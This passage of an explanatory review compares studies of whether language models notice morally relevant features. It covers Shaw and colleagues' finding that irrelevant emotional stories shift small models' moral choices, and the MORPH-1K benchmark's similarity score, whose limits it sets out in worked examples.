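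These differences are moderate, and the human answers had an advantage because Kilov and colleagues collected several for each story and used the best one. Professional philosophers did no better than the other people, perhaps because noticing moral features doesn't depend on academic training, or because the raters' choices were too crude a measure to detect expertise. The first set of stories may also have appeared in the models' training data, so the experiment can't show how much of the decline on the second set came from irrelevant detail alone.

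In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) placed irrelevant material, such as a short story about a pleasant picnic or a foul smell, before otherwise unchanged moral questions. Language models then chose between two actions, such as helping or ignoring the victim of a hit-and-run. Unpleasant stories made Llama-3.2-3B, a small model, over 30 per cent less likely on average to choose the action that followed a moral rule, even in clear-cut cases.

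The headline figure compares an unpleasant story with no story. Compared with a neutral story, the largest average drop for any model was a little over 10 per cent, so adding any story, even a neutral one, caused much of the effect on Llama. Three of the four main models had only 3 or 4 billion parameters. GPT-4.1, the largest, was less affected, and Shaw and colleagues found no significant change in its judgements on two of the three sets of moral questions. Letting a model reason before answering reduced the effect but didn't remove it, and telling models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably help.

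Qwen3-4B's written reasoning suggests how an irrelevant story can affect a model's choice. The model considered that an untidy roommate might have put the user in a bad mood, and used this to predict what the user would do. Shaw and colleagues point out that training to produce probable text may conflict with training to produce ethical answers if people often behave badly after bad experiences. In that case the model treated the question of what someone should do partly as a question about what they would do, rather than missing a moral feature.

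### Eight models and a thousand cases

*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Guyot and colleagues, 2026), a later study, reaches a more optimistic conclusion. Its team includes most of the researchers behind *Discerning What Matters*. Their benchmark, MORPH-1K, has 1,000 moral cases that cover harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity in settings from family life to the treatment of outsiders. They asked eight recent models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to list every morally relevant feature of each case. They then asked again after adding irrelevant details, an unrelated conversation, or one of Shaw and colleagues' emotional stories.

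A model that tracks the right features should list much the same ones each time. To compare two lists, Kilov and colleagues used another network to turn each feature into a vector. For every feature in list $A$ they found the closest match in list $B$, and then took the average:

$$S = \frac{1}{|A|} \sum_{a \in A} \max_{b \in B} \cos(a, b)$$

They compared the lists in both directions because the lists often differed in length. To establish what counts as a low score, they also compared lists from unrelated cases, which scored between 0.57 and 0.69 on average, depending on the model. With the irrelevant material added, the eight models averaged between 0.80 and 0.86. A much smaller model, with half a billion parameters, scored close to or below the level for unrelated cases in several conditions, so the measure can detect some failures.

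A model can score high with incomplete lists, because the score measures only how similar the lists stay. Suppose a case describes two parents quarrelling while a child listens from the stairs, and a model never lists the child. When a story about a picnic is added, the model still omits the child, so the two lists match and the score stays high. A model that gave the same vague list every time would score just as high. Kilov and colleagues acknowledge that stability is necessary but not sufficient for moral sensitivity, and they recommend occasional checks on the quality of the answers. For evidence that models do well without added noise, they rely on comparisons with people that were published before these eight models came out.

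The average can also hide a feature that the noise does remove. Suppose a model lists five features of the original case and drops one of them when the irrelevant material appears. If the other four match at 0.9 and the closest match for the missing one is 0.6, the score is

$$\frac{4 \times 0.9 + 0.6}{5} = 0.84$$

which is within the range that the eight models achieved. The noise did often change the number of features that the models listed. Kilov and colleagues think this was mostly a change in how finely the models divided the same content, but they accept that their measure may be too coarse to rule out real omissions.

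The three studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Shaw and colleagues measured which action a model chose, and an unpleasant story can change how a model weighs features without changing which ones it lists. *Discerning What Matters* removed loaded language from its stories. MORPH-1K favoured cases with the clearest moral vocabulary and added irrelevant detail around them, so a model could often find the relevant features by their wording. The models in MORPH-1K were also newer and had more time to reason. Separating these explanations would require testing the same models on both kinds of story.

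MORPH-1K also asked the models directly for morally relevant features, so it is closer to Shin's open instruction than to his focused one. A model that lists an injured bystander when asked for such features might still omit the bystander from a report on traffic flow, as GPT-4o omitted a collapsed lung from a report on a nodule.
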